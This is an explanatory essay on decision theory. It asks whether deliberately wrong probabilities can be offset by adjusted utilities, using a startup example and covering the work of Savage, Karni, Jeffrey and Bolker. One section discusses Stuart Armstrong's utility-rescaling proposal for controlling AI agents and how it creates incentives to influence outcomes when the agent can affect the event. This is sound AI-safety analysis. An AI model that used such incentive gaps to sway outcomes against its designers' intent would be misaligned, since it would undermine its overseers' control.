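# Using deliberately wrong probabilities to simplify decisions, and what goes wrong

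## The question, and the ideas it needs

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule uses probabilities, which measure how likely each possibility is, and utilities, which measure how good or bad each result would be for the person choosing. For each option, the rule multiplies each utility by the matching probability and adds up the products, then recommends the option with the largest sum. Since only the products enter the sum, a utility that is too low can in principle make up for a probability that is too high. Someone could therefore use wrong probabilities on purpose, because they are more pleasant to believe or simpler to work with, and still choose well.

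On 26 July 2022 the AI researcher Thomas Kwa published *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post argues that any given action fits many different combinations of beliefs and values. A comment under the post, *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?*, applies the idea to a startup. The commenter has a business idea and wants to maximize expected profit. A 10% chance of making $9 billion and a 90% chance of making $1 billion both give an expected profit of $0.9 billion, but the commenter would be much more comfortable believing in the 90% chance. The question is why the commenter shouldn't hold the more comfortable belief if both lead to the same decisions.

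The commenter gives three reasons why this does not always work. First, for anyone with a limited picture of the world, changing one probability also changes other probabilities. Second, probabilities that match real frequencies make it easier to find the right action, because nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probability and utility than to learn each separately. Third, when new evidence arrives, an ordinary update from the inflated probability changes expected utility too little. The comment is only a few lines long, and its writer calls the first two reasons "ideas", so they are better read as conjectures to examine than as established results.

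### Expected utility, and the trouble with billions

The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its results across all possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on making decisions with explicit probabilities, gives a simple example with money. A traveller can pay $10 for insurance that refunds a $500 airfare, and thinks there is a 1% chance of needing it. One percent of $500 is $5, so the insurance costs more than it is worth on average.

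A state is one full way the relevant facts could be, where the agent's choice doesn't affect which state is actual. Rain this afternoon is a state for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility more generally, as a sum over outcomes in which each outcome's probability is conditional on the act. That definition agrees with the one used here when the act doesn't affect the state. Working with states excludes, for now, cases such as a founder whose confidence makes her work harder and so raises her chance of success.

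Utility is not the same as money, and a reply to the startup comment objects on this ground. The replier holds that once a person has about $10 million, the rest is "just points on a scoreboard". A 90% chance of $1 billion is then almost ten times as good as a small chance of $9 billion, not equal to it. (The replier puts the small chance at 9% and the original comment at 10%, but the argument is the same.) On this view, the 90% gamble feels better because it is better, and a founder who draws her motivation from it is fooling herself about what she really has.

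The replier also doubts that any finite prize, at 9%, could match a 90% chance of $1 billion. That is true only if utility has a ceiling, or something close to one. Suppose instead that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same, and that the founder starts with $100,000. Then a 10% chance of roughly 10<sup>41</sup> dollars would be as good as a 90% chance of $1 billion, though nobody could ever pay that much.

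The objection is right about billionaires, but it doesn't remove the puzzle. The commenter assumed the goal was to maximize expected profit, and anyone who finds that odd can state the payoffs in utility from the start. A 10% chance of 9 units of utility and a 90% chance of 1 unit have the same expected utility, however much money it takes to produce them. Later examples therefore assume that utility is linear in money, so $9 billion is nine times as good as $1 billion. This may be fairly close to true for a founder who plans to give the money away, but it isn't for one who plans to spend it.

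This report uses one example throughout. The startup pays 9 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, measured in billions of dollars and so, under that assumption, in units of utility. The founder can instead sell the idea now for a sure 1.2. "Success" here means that the market wants the product, which doesn't depend on who builds the company.

| Option | Success (10%) | Failure (90%) | Expected utility |
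|---|---|---|---|
| Build the startup | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sell the idea now | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

She should sell. If she adopts the comfortable belief, a 90% chance of 1, building is still worth 0.9 and she still sells. If she raises the probability to 90% but leaves the prize at 9, building appears to be worth 8.1, so she turns the buyer down and loses 0.3 in expected utility, or $300 million.

### Accurate probabilities and limited reasoners

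A deliberately wrong probability is wrong compared with the accurate one, which here means the probability that the agent's evidence supports before any deliberate change. If the founder knows that about one in ten comparable ventures succeeded, and knows nothing that sets hers apart, her accurate probability of success is 10%. If her startup does succeed, that would not show that 10% was a mistake.

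Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies across many judgments. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain on a hundred days is calibrated at that figure if it rains on about twenty of them. Calibration is easier to check than accuracy but does not guarantee it. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated over the year, even if she ignores a storm front overhead. The founder, however, has only one startup, and its success or failure is very little evidence of whether 10% or 90% was the better number.

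The effect of evidence is easiest to calculate using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of rain is odds of 1:4. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on the claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If dark clouds at noon are three times as likely on days when it later rains as on days when it doesn't, their likelihood ratio is 3. Updating means multiplying the odds by this ratio. Seeing dark clouds at noon therefore raises the odds of rain from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

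An ideal agent would carry out every such update for everything it believes, but no real agent can. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the problem with a robot that has beliefs about just 50 logically independent propositions. The probability that two propositions are both true does not in general follow from the probability of each, so storing 50 probabilities is not enough. Without simplifying assumptions, the robot needs a probability for every combination of true and false, and there are 2<sup>50</sup> of those, about 1.1 quadrillion. It would then have to revise them whenever it learned something.

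People have limited computing power as well as limited memory. In another of the textbook's examples, a person has ten seconds to name the prime factors of 82,717 for a prize of £100. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the person already accepts. An ideal agent would be certain of it at once, but most people would fail to win the prize.

A bounded reasoner is an agent that cannot store or compute a probability for every combination of facts. It relies instead on a simplified world-model, a linked set of beliefs from which it derives probabilities as it needs them. The founder, for example, has probably never stored a figure for "the product succeeds, a competitor enters and interest rates rise". If somebody asks, she works one out from her views on customers, rivals and the economy. She also uses those views to judge the startup's chances, which is why the worry about side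 effects raised in the comment applies to bounded reasoners in particular.

### Believing a number, calculating with it, acting as if it were true

A person can "use" a wrong probability in three different ways, and Kwa's post has an example of each. The first two involve Bart, an investor who buys bonds rather than stocks. Bart may overestimate the chance of losing money, perhaps because he grew up during a financial crash. Or his estimate may be accurate, but the money is his retirement fund and a loss would hurt him badly, so he behaves as if he had an exaggerated fear of losses. The third example is the professional trader, who has a good idea of how likely losses are but often calculates with a higher probability because it makes the mathematics easier.

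A founder who truly believes she has a 90% chance of success has no other figure to use when she decides whether to hire, borrow or give up her lease. If she only enters 90% in a spreadsheet, and cuts the prize to match, she still knows that the chance is 10% and can return to that figure when a new question comes up. However, she must keep track of which figure to use where. The commenter liked thinking that the startup would probably work, but a spreadsheet entry gives little of that comfort to a founder who knows it probably won't. Simpler arithmetic is a separate benefit, which she might get without deceiving herself.

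A person can act as if a probability were true without using any number. Suppose the founder refuses the offer of 1.2. An observer who assumes that she cares only about money will conclude that she puts the chance of success above 13.3%, the point at which building becomes the better option. But she may put it at 10% and refuse because she wants to run her own company. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the principle of maximizing expected utility is about which acts to choose and does not require the agent to calculate anything. A musician who stopped to compute the expected utility of each possible next note would ruin the performance, but her trained habits may still pick the best notes.

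Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what somebody believes. Kwa illustrates this with two philanthropists, April and Autumn, who at first fund a malaria charity. They put the chance that research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) will work at 0.001%, and count success as equal to saving 10 billion lives. The expected value is 100,000 lives, less than the malaria charity can offer. April then raises her probability to 10%. Autumn keeps the old probability, but moral arguments about the long-term future persuade her to count success as equal to saving 100 trillion lives. The expected value is now 1 billion lives for each of them, and they both switch their funding to alignment. Someone who saw only the grants could not tell that April had changed her probability and Autumn her values.

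### Adjusting one payoff, or all of them

Kwa infers that April and Autumn will make the same funding decisions. That is correct for the choice between these two causes, because their different beliefs and values offset each other. They don't offset each other for other kinds of option, such as a bet on whether alignment research will work. Both should reject the bet at even money, but April thinks the research has a one-in-ten chance of working and Autumn thinks success is next to impossible, so at long enough odds April would accept and Autumn would still refuse.

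The startup swap has the same limitation. The founder raises the probability of success from 10% to 90% and cuts the prize for building from 9 to 1. This is partial compensation, because she changes a probability but adjusts only the payoff of the option she has in mind. It gives the right answer in the choice between building and selling only because the sale brings in 1.2 whether the product succeeds or fails, so selling has the same expected utility at any probability of success.

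A second buyer now offers her 5, payable only if the product succeeds. At the accurate probability of 10%, this offer is worth 0.5, which makes it the worst of her three options. A founder who has adjusted her numbers for building alone will use 90% instead, value the offer at 4.5, and take it over a sure 1.2.

Full compensation would have prevented the mistake. It means rescaling the utility of every option in every state so that probability times utility stays the same. All utilities have to shrink in the state where the product succeeds, including the utility of the second buyer's offer, and grow in the state where it fails. This applies even to the plain cash sale, so the founder would have to count the same $1.2 billion as worth much less if the product succeeds than if it fails. Decision theorists call a utility that differs from state to state for the same result a state-dependent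 utility.

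## When wrong probabilities leave every choice unchanged

Full compensation works in any decision problem where the agent's choice doesn't affect the state, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Write p(s) for the accurate probability of state s, and U(a, s) for the utility of option a in that state. The expected utility of a is then the sum of p(s) × U(a, s) over all states. Now pick any other probabilities q that are zero in exactly the states where p is zero, and give each option a new utility in each state:

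V(a, s) = p(s) × U(a, s) / q(s)

Multiplying V(a, s) by q(s) gives back p(s) × U(a, s), so every term in the expected utility sum is the same as before (states with probability zero add nothing either way). An agent who uses q and V therefore gives every option the same expected utility as she would using p and U. She makes the same choice from any set of options, including options nobody has thought of yet.

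The condition about zeros is needed because the formula divides by q. If the founder sets the probability of failure to zero when it is really 90%, whatever happens in that state drops out of her sum, no matter what finite utility she assigns it. Giving some probability to a state that p rules out does less harm. The formula then makes every option worth zero in that state, so her choices stay correct, but she can't recover her old utilities there from the new ones.

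Other utilities work as well as V. Suppose the founder adds 5 to the utility of every option in the failure state. The expected utility of each option rises by 5 times the probability of failure, so their order and the gaps between them don't change. She can add a different constant in each state, provided it is the same for every option within that state. She can also multiply all utilities in all states by one positive number. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008), the economist Edi Karni draws on earlier work by Peter Wakker to give conditions under which these are the only adjustments possible if the agent is to keep ranking options by adding up one term per state. The conditions include at least three terms and preferences without sudden jumps. A complete record of someone's choices therefore fixes the product of probability and utility in each state, up to these adjustments,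 but not the probability and utility separately.

Statisticians reached this conclusion decades ago. Herman Rubin published a version in 1987, and Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane set out the exchange between probabilities and state-dependent utilities in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Rubin had been looking for something else. According to Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, he wanted a consistent way of deciding that did not amount to maximizing expected utility, and so he assumed as little as he could. He started from what a person would pick out of each possible set of options, allowing her to randomize among them. His early axioms give her a separate utility scale for each state. A further axiom, equivalent to the "sure-thing principle" of the statistician Leonard Savage, joins the scales together. (The principle is roughly that a state in which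 two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them.)

Rubin ended up with a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights need not be probabilities, because the unit on each state's utility scale is arbitrary. If a person measures utility in one state in units half as large, her numbers for that state double, and its weight has to halve. Rubin compared the difficulty with that of adding up different people's utilities, where there is no general way to tell whether ten pounds means more to Ann than to Bob. The comparison is suggestive but may overstate the problem, because one person can imagine both states and ask herself in which she would rather have the ten pounds, while Ann and Bob have no similar way to settle the matter. Rubin did not object to separating probabilities from utilities, or to adding axioms that would separate them, but he argued that a person could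 choose coherently without the separation or the extra axioms.

### The startup, fully compensated

To change the founder's probability of success from 10% to 90%, the formula multiplies every utility in the success state by one ninth (0.1/0.9) and every utility in the failure state by nine (0.9/0.1).

| Option | Success (used as 90%) | Failure (used as 10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
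| Build the startup | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sell the idea now for 1.2 | 0.133 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Accept 5, payable only on success | 0.556 | 0 | 0.5 |

The expected utilities match the accurate ones, and she sells. The second buyer's offer ranks last again, although it looked like the best of the three when she had adjusted only the payoff from building.

Suppose a startup founder has a 10% chance of winning 9 but treats it as a 90% chance of winning 1. If failure pays nothing, building is worth 0.9 either way. If failure would also leave her with debts of 0.2, building is worth 0.72 at the accurate probability. To get the same value with the wrong probability, she has to multiply the debt by nine, to 1.8, because she now gives failure a 10% chance instead of 90%. If she adjusted only the prize, she would value building at 0.88, because the debt would lower her estimate by 0.02 instead of 0.18.

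The strange row is the cash sale, which she has to value at 0.133 in the success state and 10.8 in the failure state, a ratio of 81. The accurate odds of success are 1:9 and hers are 9:1, so she has multiplied the odds by 81. To compensate, she has to value a dollar 81 times as much in the failure state as in the success state. Adding a constant to the value of every option in a state can't reduce this ratio, because it doesn't change how much an extra dollar is worth there.

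The simpler-looking probability makes her utilities more complicated. With the accurate probability, she could read every payoff directly as an amount of money. Now the same sum has a different value in each state, so before she can consider a new offer she has to split it by state and convert each part at a different rate. With more states there would be more rates. She also needs the accurate probability, 10%, to calculate the rates, and anyone who has her rates and her 90% can recover the 10% by multiplying 90% by one ninth.

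State-dependent utilities can make sense. Insurance economists commonly assume that money is worth more or less to people depending on their health, which is plainly reasonable for someone who would need expensive care. The founder has no such reason to value money 81 times as much after a failure, and she does so only because she has changed a probability.

### Changing the utilities and keeping the belief

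The same algebra can serve the opposite purpose. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted an artificial agent to act as if it held a false belief without holding it, because he thought false beliefs might be dangerous and unstable. In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong (2015) considers an agent with accurate probabilities and an event X that it can't affect. He wants to make the agent behave as if the odds of X were twice what they are.

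The advantage of one action over another is the probability of X times the difference between their utilities if X happens, plus the probability of not-X times the difference if it doesn't. Doubling the odds of X doubles the first part relative to the second. Doubling all utilities where X holds, without changing the probabilities, has the same effect. Doubling the odds also divides both parts by a positive number, so that the probabilities still add up to 1, but that number is the same for every pair of actions, so the agent makes the same choices either way.

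The founder builds whether she doubles her odds of success or her utilities in the success state. Doubling the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 gives a probability of about 18%, which makes building worth 1.64 and selling 1.2. Keeping the probability at 10% and doubling the utilities makes building worth 1.8 and selling 1.32. The margins, 0.44 and 0.48, differ by a factor of 1.1, the number the probabilities were divided by to make them add up to 1.

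At its extreme, the method multiplies every utility by zero where X fails. The agent then has nothing to gain or lose in that case, so it acts as if X were certain. Armstrong had used this in earlier proposals for controlling AI systems. The reverse is not possible. If an agent actually gave not-X a probability of zero, changing its utilities could not restore the terms for not-X in its expected utility calculation.

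A commenter challenged Armstrong to explain how one method could be dangerous and the other safe if the two always produce the same behaviour. Part of his answer was that changing one probability means changing related ones too.

The equivalence also depends on the agent being unable to affect X. Multiplying utilities scales them from a zero point, and the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. This makes no difference if the agent can't affect X, because only the differences in utility between options within each state affect its choice. But if the agent can make X more or less likely, it also has to compare being in the X state with being in the other one, so the choice of zero point can change its decision.

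Suppose the founder has already sold her idea for 1.2 but can still influence whether the market wants the product, for instance by praising or criticizing it in public. With her original utilities she has no reason to do either, since she keeps the 1.2 in any case. If her utilities in the success state are doubled, what she does depends on where her utility scale has its zero, although this choice made no difference to her preferences before the doubling. If the zero is at zero dollars, the sale is now worth 2.4 if the product succeeds and 1.2 if it fails, so she will praise the product. If the zero is at 2.4, the sale was worth −1.2 in both states and is now worth −2.4 on success, so she will criticize it. She remains indifferent only if the zero is at 1.2.

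Full compensation has the same weakness. In the table above, the sale is worth 0.133 on success and 10.8 on failure, so a founder who had sold and really held these values would want the product to fail and would try to make it fail. She could subtract 10.67 from every option in the failure state, which would make the sale equally good in both states. But if the buyer had paid 2.4, she would have to subtract 21.33. She must subtract the same constant from every option in a state, so no constant makes her indifferent between success and failure at both prices.

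Armstrong's remedy is to choose the constant so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not X happens. But calculating the constant requires the agent's own probabilities for many possible worlds, so a designer can't simply apply it from outside. An agent that is indifferent overall may also stop being indifferent as events unfold. In Armstrong's example, X is the result of a coin flip, and the agent starts to care how the coin lands when somebody it dislikes bets on it before the flip. To prevent this, the designer would need to balance the utilities separately for everything that could happen before X, which is why Armstrong's earlier proposals had become so complicated.

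### Why Savage's probabilities are unique

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) seems to contradict the claim that choices can't separate probability from utility. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of postulates ranks options by expected utility, and that the probabilities in the calculation are unique. The founder's choices obey the postulates whether she uses 10% with her original utilities or 90% with the compensated ones, so the theorem may seem to rule out one of the two pairs.

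The founder's choices fit both 10% and 90%, but Savage's theorem selects 10% because it assumes that each result has the same utility in whichever state it occurs. A sale that brings $1.2 billion in every state must then have the same utility in every state. The 90% probability breaks this requirement, since it needs the sale to be worth 0.133 in one state and 10.8 in the other. Savage's method would therefore return 10% from the choices of a founder who sincerely believes 90% and has fully adjusted her utilities to compensate.

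Karni calls the assumption "devoid of behavioral content". None of the postulates implies it, and no choice could refute it. He shows that infinitely many other probabilities fit the same preferences, using a form of the compensation formula that also covers infinitely many states. He concludes that even if a person's beliefs take the form of probabilities, nobody can tell from her choices whether they match Savage's.

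In 1963, the statistician Francis Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann found an easier way to derive a unique probability. They assumed a finite number of states and let the prizes be lotteries with known chances, such as bets on a roulette wheel. The known chances help measure how much more a person wants one prize than another within a state. To compare one state with another, however, Anscombe and Aumann also had to assume that how much the person wants a prize doesn't depend on the state.

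Some failures of this assumption show up in behaviour. Aumann described one possible case in a letter to Savage, and Baccelli (2015) works through several versions of it in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband, who might be a surgeon in Baccelli's version, has a view on her chances, and a decision theorist tries to learn it by offering him bets.

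In one version Mr. Smith thinks his wife's operation has a 50% chance of success, and he would become more cautious about money if she died. Baccelli represents this by letting the utility of money equal the amount if she lives and its square root if she dies. Mr. Smith can bet either that the operation succeeds in a particular way, which he gives a 10% chance, or that it fails. If the prize is 100, the first bet is worth 10 to him and the second only 5, so he seems to think the 10% event is more likely than the 50% one. If the prize is 9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, and he seems to think the opposite. Savage's fourth postulate rules this out by requiring that the size of the prize not affect which bet a person prefers. Mr. Smith has made no mistake by violating it, because, as Baccelli notes, the postulate is a condition for measuring beliefs by bets, and it would be odd to call a man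 irrational because grief would change his attitude to risk.

In another version, Mr. Smith would give up worldly things if his wife died, and would then rather have no money. So he prefers a bet on something impossible, which never pays, to a bet on her death. Taken at face value, this preference would mean that he considers her death less likely than something impossible. Another of Savage's postulates rules this case out.

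The kind of state-dependence that matters for the founder passes every test, so bets don't reveal it. Suppose that Mr. Smith puts the chance of success at 50% and that any amount of money would be twice as useful to him if his wife died. His bets are consistent, and they look exactly like those of a man who values money the same in both states and puts the chance of her death at two in three. Savage's fourth postulate allows this. Baccelli shows that it amounts to requiring the utility scales in different states to be the same except for their unit and zero point, and doubling the usefulness of money changes only the unit.

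A defender of Savage can answer that the results need fuller descriptions. "A hundred pounds with his wife" and "a hundred pounds without her" would then be separate results for Mr. Smith, and each could have a fixed utility. This is a fair account of what he cares about, but Savage's theorem requires preferences among all possible ways of assigning results to states, including one in which Mr. Smith gets "a hundred pounds without her" in the state where she survives. No one can offer him that, and it isn't clear what preferring it would mean.

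90% is still a worse belief than 10%, because changing the founder's utilities doesn't change her evidence. The theorems leave open whether an observer could find out from her choices which number she believes. Robert Nau, a decision theorist, goes further and denies that pure belief can be measured at all. But Wechsler quotes Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, as holding that a person's initial probabilities express their own belief and so can't be unknown to them. If de Finetti is right, the founder knows which number she believes, even if nobody watching her can tell.

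### Dollars and yen

A utility that makes the same dollar 81 times more valuable in one state than in another looks contrived, but common sense doesn't always pick out the right description. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give an example with three states, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. A person can have one of three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state and nothing in the other two. She doesn't mind which she gets. If a dollar has the same utility to her in every state, she must give each state a probability of 1/3.

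In yen, the first ticket pays 100 in the first state, the second pays 125 in the second state, and the third pays 150 in the third. These are the same tickets, because she can change the money on the spot, so she still doesn't mind which she gets. But if a yen has the same utility in every state, the ticket that pays the fewest yen must pay in the most probable state. The probabilities must be proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, which makes them 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. Each ticket then has an expected payment of about 40.5 yen.

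Both analyses correctly apply the assumption of state-independent utility to the same preferences. They give different probabilities because the exchange rate between dollars and yen changes from state to state, so the two currencies can't both have constant utility (unless money has no value to her). Her choices give no reason to favour either currency. An observer could often sensibly choose dollars if she lives in Chicago and yen if she lives in Osaka, but he would be relying on what he knows about her shopping, not on her bets.

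The founder's compensation is also a change of currency, in which the unit is a security worth $9 billion if her product succeeds and about $111 million if it fails. In these units, the startup pays 1 or 0 and the cash sale pays 0.133 or 10.8, the same figures as in the compensated table. An observer who assumed that one unit had the same utility in both states would conclude from her choices that she puts the chance of success at 90%. Hardly anyone would assume that, because the security is obviously worth more when the product succeeds. With dollars and yen, there is much less reason to prefer one unit over the other, but the resulting probabilities still differ by up to seven percentage points.

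### Asking about hypothetical choices

One way to separate belief from value is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) presents a theory of this kind. It uses both a person's actual preferences and the preferences she would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities for the states, and it requires the two to be consistent.

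We could ask the founder to assume that the chance of success is exactly 50%, then have her choose between receiving $1 billion if the product succeeds and $1 billion if it fails. If she values money the same in both states, she won't mind which she gets. If she held the compensated values, she would strongly prefer the money on failure, and it would take $81 billion on success to change her mind. Because the question fixes the probability, any difference in her answer must come from her utilities.

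We can then infer her beliefs from her actual preferences. Both founders are indifferent between $9 billion on success and $1 billion on failure. One values money equally in both states, so she must think failure is nine times as likely as success, which gives success a probability of 10%. The other values each dollar 81 times as much on failure, so she must think success is nine times as likely as failure, which gives it a probability of 90%. The hypothetical question therefore distinguishes two people who would always make the same actual choices.

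According to Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, however, the 1983 theory does not guarantee unique beliefs, because the hypothetical probabilities in it are arbitrary. They favour another system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, which does guarantee uniqueness. Karni and Schmeidler (2016) present a generalized form of it in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*. They add a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes combine a state and a payoff, such as "the product succeeds and you get $1 billion". Within any one state, these preferences must agree with the person's preferences among ordinary options. The resulting probabilities can differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even where a person's preferences look state-independent, and Karni and Mongin argue that in such cases the new system's probabilities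 represent her beliefs and Anscombe and Aumann's do not.

The remedy is weak because it relies on preferences that nobody can turn into choices. A decision theorist can sell Mr. Smith a bet on the operation, but can't give him a lottery ticket that has "your wife survives and you receive £100" as one of its prizes. Mr. Smith can only say what he would prefer, and he may not know or may not be honest. Economists have traditionally relied on choices to avoid depending on what people say about themselves. If they are willing to accept Mr. Smith's answers about imaginary lotteries, they could also ask him directly what he thinks his wife's chances are. Baccelli accepts that the remedy needs preferences that extend beyond choices, and argues that any complete solution will need them too. He takes this as a sign that studying belief through choice alone has limits.

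Karni's 2008 theory still relies only on choices, but it drops the assumption that the person can't affect what happens. In one of his examples, a woman gets the result of a cholesterol test, then chooses a diet and an exercise routine, which affect her risk of a heart attack, and at the same time chooses how much insurance to buy. How much she does to lower the risk depends on how bad a heart attack would be for her, given her insurance. Her plans for different test results therefore reveal more about her values than bets alone would. Karni can use these plans to identify bets whose payments exactly offset the effect of her health on her wellbeing, and then use those bets to derive unique probabilities. The comparison between states, which disrupted Armstrong's scaling, provides evidence here. Baccelli, in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2021), has since argued that a solution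 may be possible even for someone who can't influence the states.

Mistakes in separating probability from utility also become harmful when a person can influence which state occurs. Karni cites work on insurance where the customer's own care affects the risk. An insurer may describe her present preferences correctly while attributing the wrong probabilities and utilities to her. When new information calls for a change of policy, the errors may no longer cancel. The insurer may then offer a policy that she gladly accepts but that gives her no reason to take the care the insurer expected.

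## Exchanging probability and value when one's own acts are events

So far the founder has assigned probabilities to the market but not to her own choice between building and selling. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this distinction in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, "I sell", "the market wants the product" and "I sell and the market wants the product" are all events of the same kind. Each has a probability and a desirability, which is the expected utility given that the event happens. This allows a second way of exchanging probability for value, with different rules from rescaling the payoffs state by state.

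Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains desirability with the event "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Suppose the swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with it, and the chance of cramp is 10%. The desirability of the swim is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The −20 is itself an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The theory assumes that every event divides further in this way, so every desirability depends partly on probabilities. Savage had used the same swim as an example of a final result with its own utility.

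The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences between events fit this scheme. One of his conditions, averaging, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when the two can't both happen. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, give the example of somebody who prefers one museum to another. Visiting one or the other should rank below visiting the favourite for certain and above visiting the second choice for certain.

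### A ratio of two measures

Write P(A) for the probability of an event and V(A) for its desirability, and let Q(A) be the two multiplied together. Desirability is then a ratio:

V(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

Vladimir Nesov put the theory in this form in a 2009 post, *Bayesian Utility*. The advantage of this form is that P and Q add in the same way. If A and B can't both happen, P for "A or B" is P for A plus P for B, and the same is true of Q. If the founder gives herself a 50% chance of building, "build and succeed" has P = 0.05 and Q = 0.45, while "build and fail" has P = 0.45 and Q = 0. Adding them gives P = 0.5 and Q = 0.45 for "build", so the ratio Q/P is 0.9, as before.

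Since the ranking depends only on the ratio, Nesov argues, nothing about P makes it the measure of belief. One can mix some of Q into P, and some of P into Q, and keep the same ranking. Bolker had already proved exactly which mixtures work. In terms of probability and desirability, they are

P′ = P × (cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

where a, b, c and d are fixed numbers, ad − bc is positive, and cV + d is positive for every event. To see that the ranking survives, take two events with desirabilities V₁ and V₂. The difference between their new desirabilities is (ad − bc)(V₁ − V₂), divided by the product of (cV₁ + d) and (cV₂ + d). Everything except V₁ − V₂ is positive, so the better event stays better.

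If c is zero, this is only the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility. Jeffrey liked to give an event that is certain a desirability of zero, so that good news is positive and bad news negative. On that scale, probabilities add up to 1 only if d is 1, so the first formula becomes P′ = P × (1 + cV). A positive c makes all good news more probable and bad news less probable, and a negative c does the opposite.

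So the agent has far less freedom than with state-by-state compensation, where any set of probabilities would do as long as it assigned zero to the same states as the original. Here one number, c, determines every change. An event that is neither good news nor bad news keeps its old probability. Two equally desirable events keep the same ratio of probabilities, because both are multiplied by the same factor.

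Preferences therefore do reveal something about belief, and another of Bolker's conditions, impartiality, relies on this. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is worse, and no two of them can happen together. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because a more probable A would raise the average more. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whichever third event one uses. Broome admits that this condition is hard to motivate without already assuming expected utility, though he thinks Savage's fourth postulate is no easier to motivate.

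### When no exchange is possible

Probabilities must stay positive, which limits c. If the worst event has a desirability of −2 on Jeffrey's scale, c must be below 0.5, or that event would have a probability of zero or less. If the best event has a desirability of 4, c must be above −0.25. A wider range of desirabilities allows a narrower range of values for c. If desirabilities have no limit in either direction, c must be zero, and the agent's preferences determine a unique probability. A limit in one direction is enough to allow some exchange between probability and value.

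Philosophers dispute whether anyone could have such preferences. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks rational agents should not, and cites the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble on ever larger prizes has infinite expected utility. Broome replies, in effect, that constructing the gamble requires assigning chosen probabilities to the prizes, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't allow because each event already has its own probability. But he also says nobody has given a clear account of what unlimited preferences would be like. For an ordinary agent, it seems safer to expect that some exchange is possible.

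### Two paths and two worlds

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski illustrates the exchange with geometry he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow on a graph, with probability P on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical, and the event's desirability is the arrow's slope, Q/P. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes every probability and every desirability, but their order by slope stays the same as long as every P remains positive.

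In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandit country worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. The worlds are equally probable, and the traveller doesn't yet know which path she will take, so each combination of world and path has a probability of 25%.

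Demski rotates the arrows by 30 degrees and admits to being unsure of the arithmetic. The table gives recomputed values, with the new probabilities scaled to add up to 100%.

| Event | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 25% | 1 | 10.6% | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 25% | −1 | 39.4% | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 25% | −0.5 | 32.2% | 0.06 |
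| Right path, Right World | 25% | 0.5 | 17.8% | 1.51 |

The gap between the paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World, not the 0.9 that Demski gives. Left is still the better path. Its desirability was 0.25 against −0.25 for right, and is now 0.97 against 0.29. A turn of 45 degrees would be too much, because it would give the golden city zero probability.

Each world is still 50% probable, since each was neither good news nor bad on average, but path and world are now correlated. Before the turn, the traveller's choice was no evidence of where she was. Now, if she goes left, she should be 75% confident that she is in Right World, and if she goes right, 69% confident that she is in Left World. Whichever path she takes, she believes she is probably in the world where it is the wrong one, but the larger payoffs exactly make up for this.

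A commenter asked how a choice could be correlated with a hidden fact in this way. Demski agreed that the "magic correlation is definitely weird" but considered it a surprising consequence of the theory rather than a misuse of it.

The false correlation does no harm as long as the traveller judges each path by the probabilities conditional on her taking it. Many decision theorists reject this way of judging options, for reasons unrelated to rotation. Broome's example is a prisoner's dilemma between selfish twins who think alike. Each twin does better by acting nasty, whatever the other does. Yet acting nice has the higher desirability, because it is evidence that the other twin will act nice too. Broome agrees with the critics that desirability is the wrong guide to action, but defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of which events would be good news.

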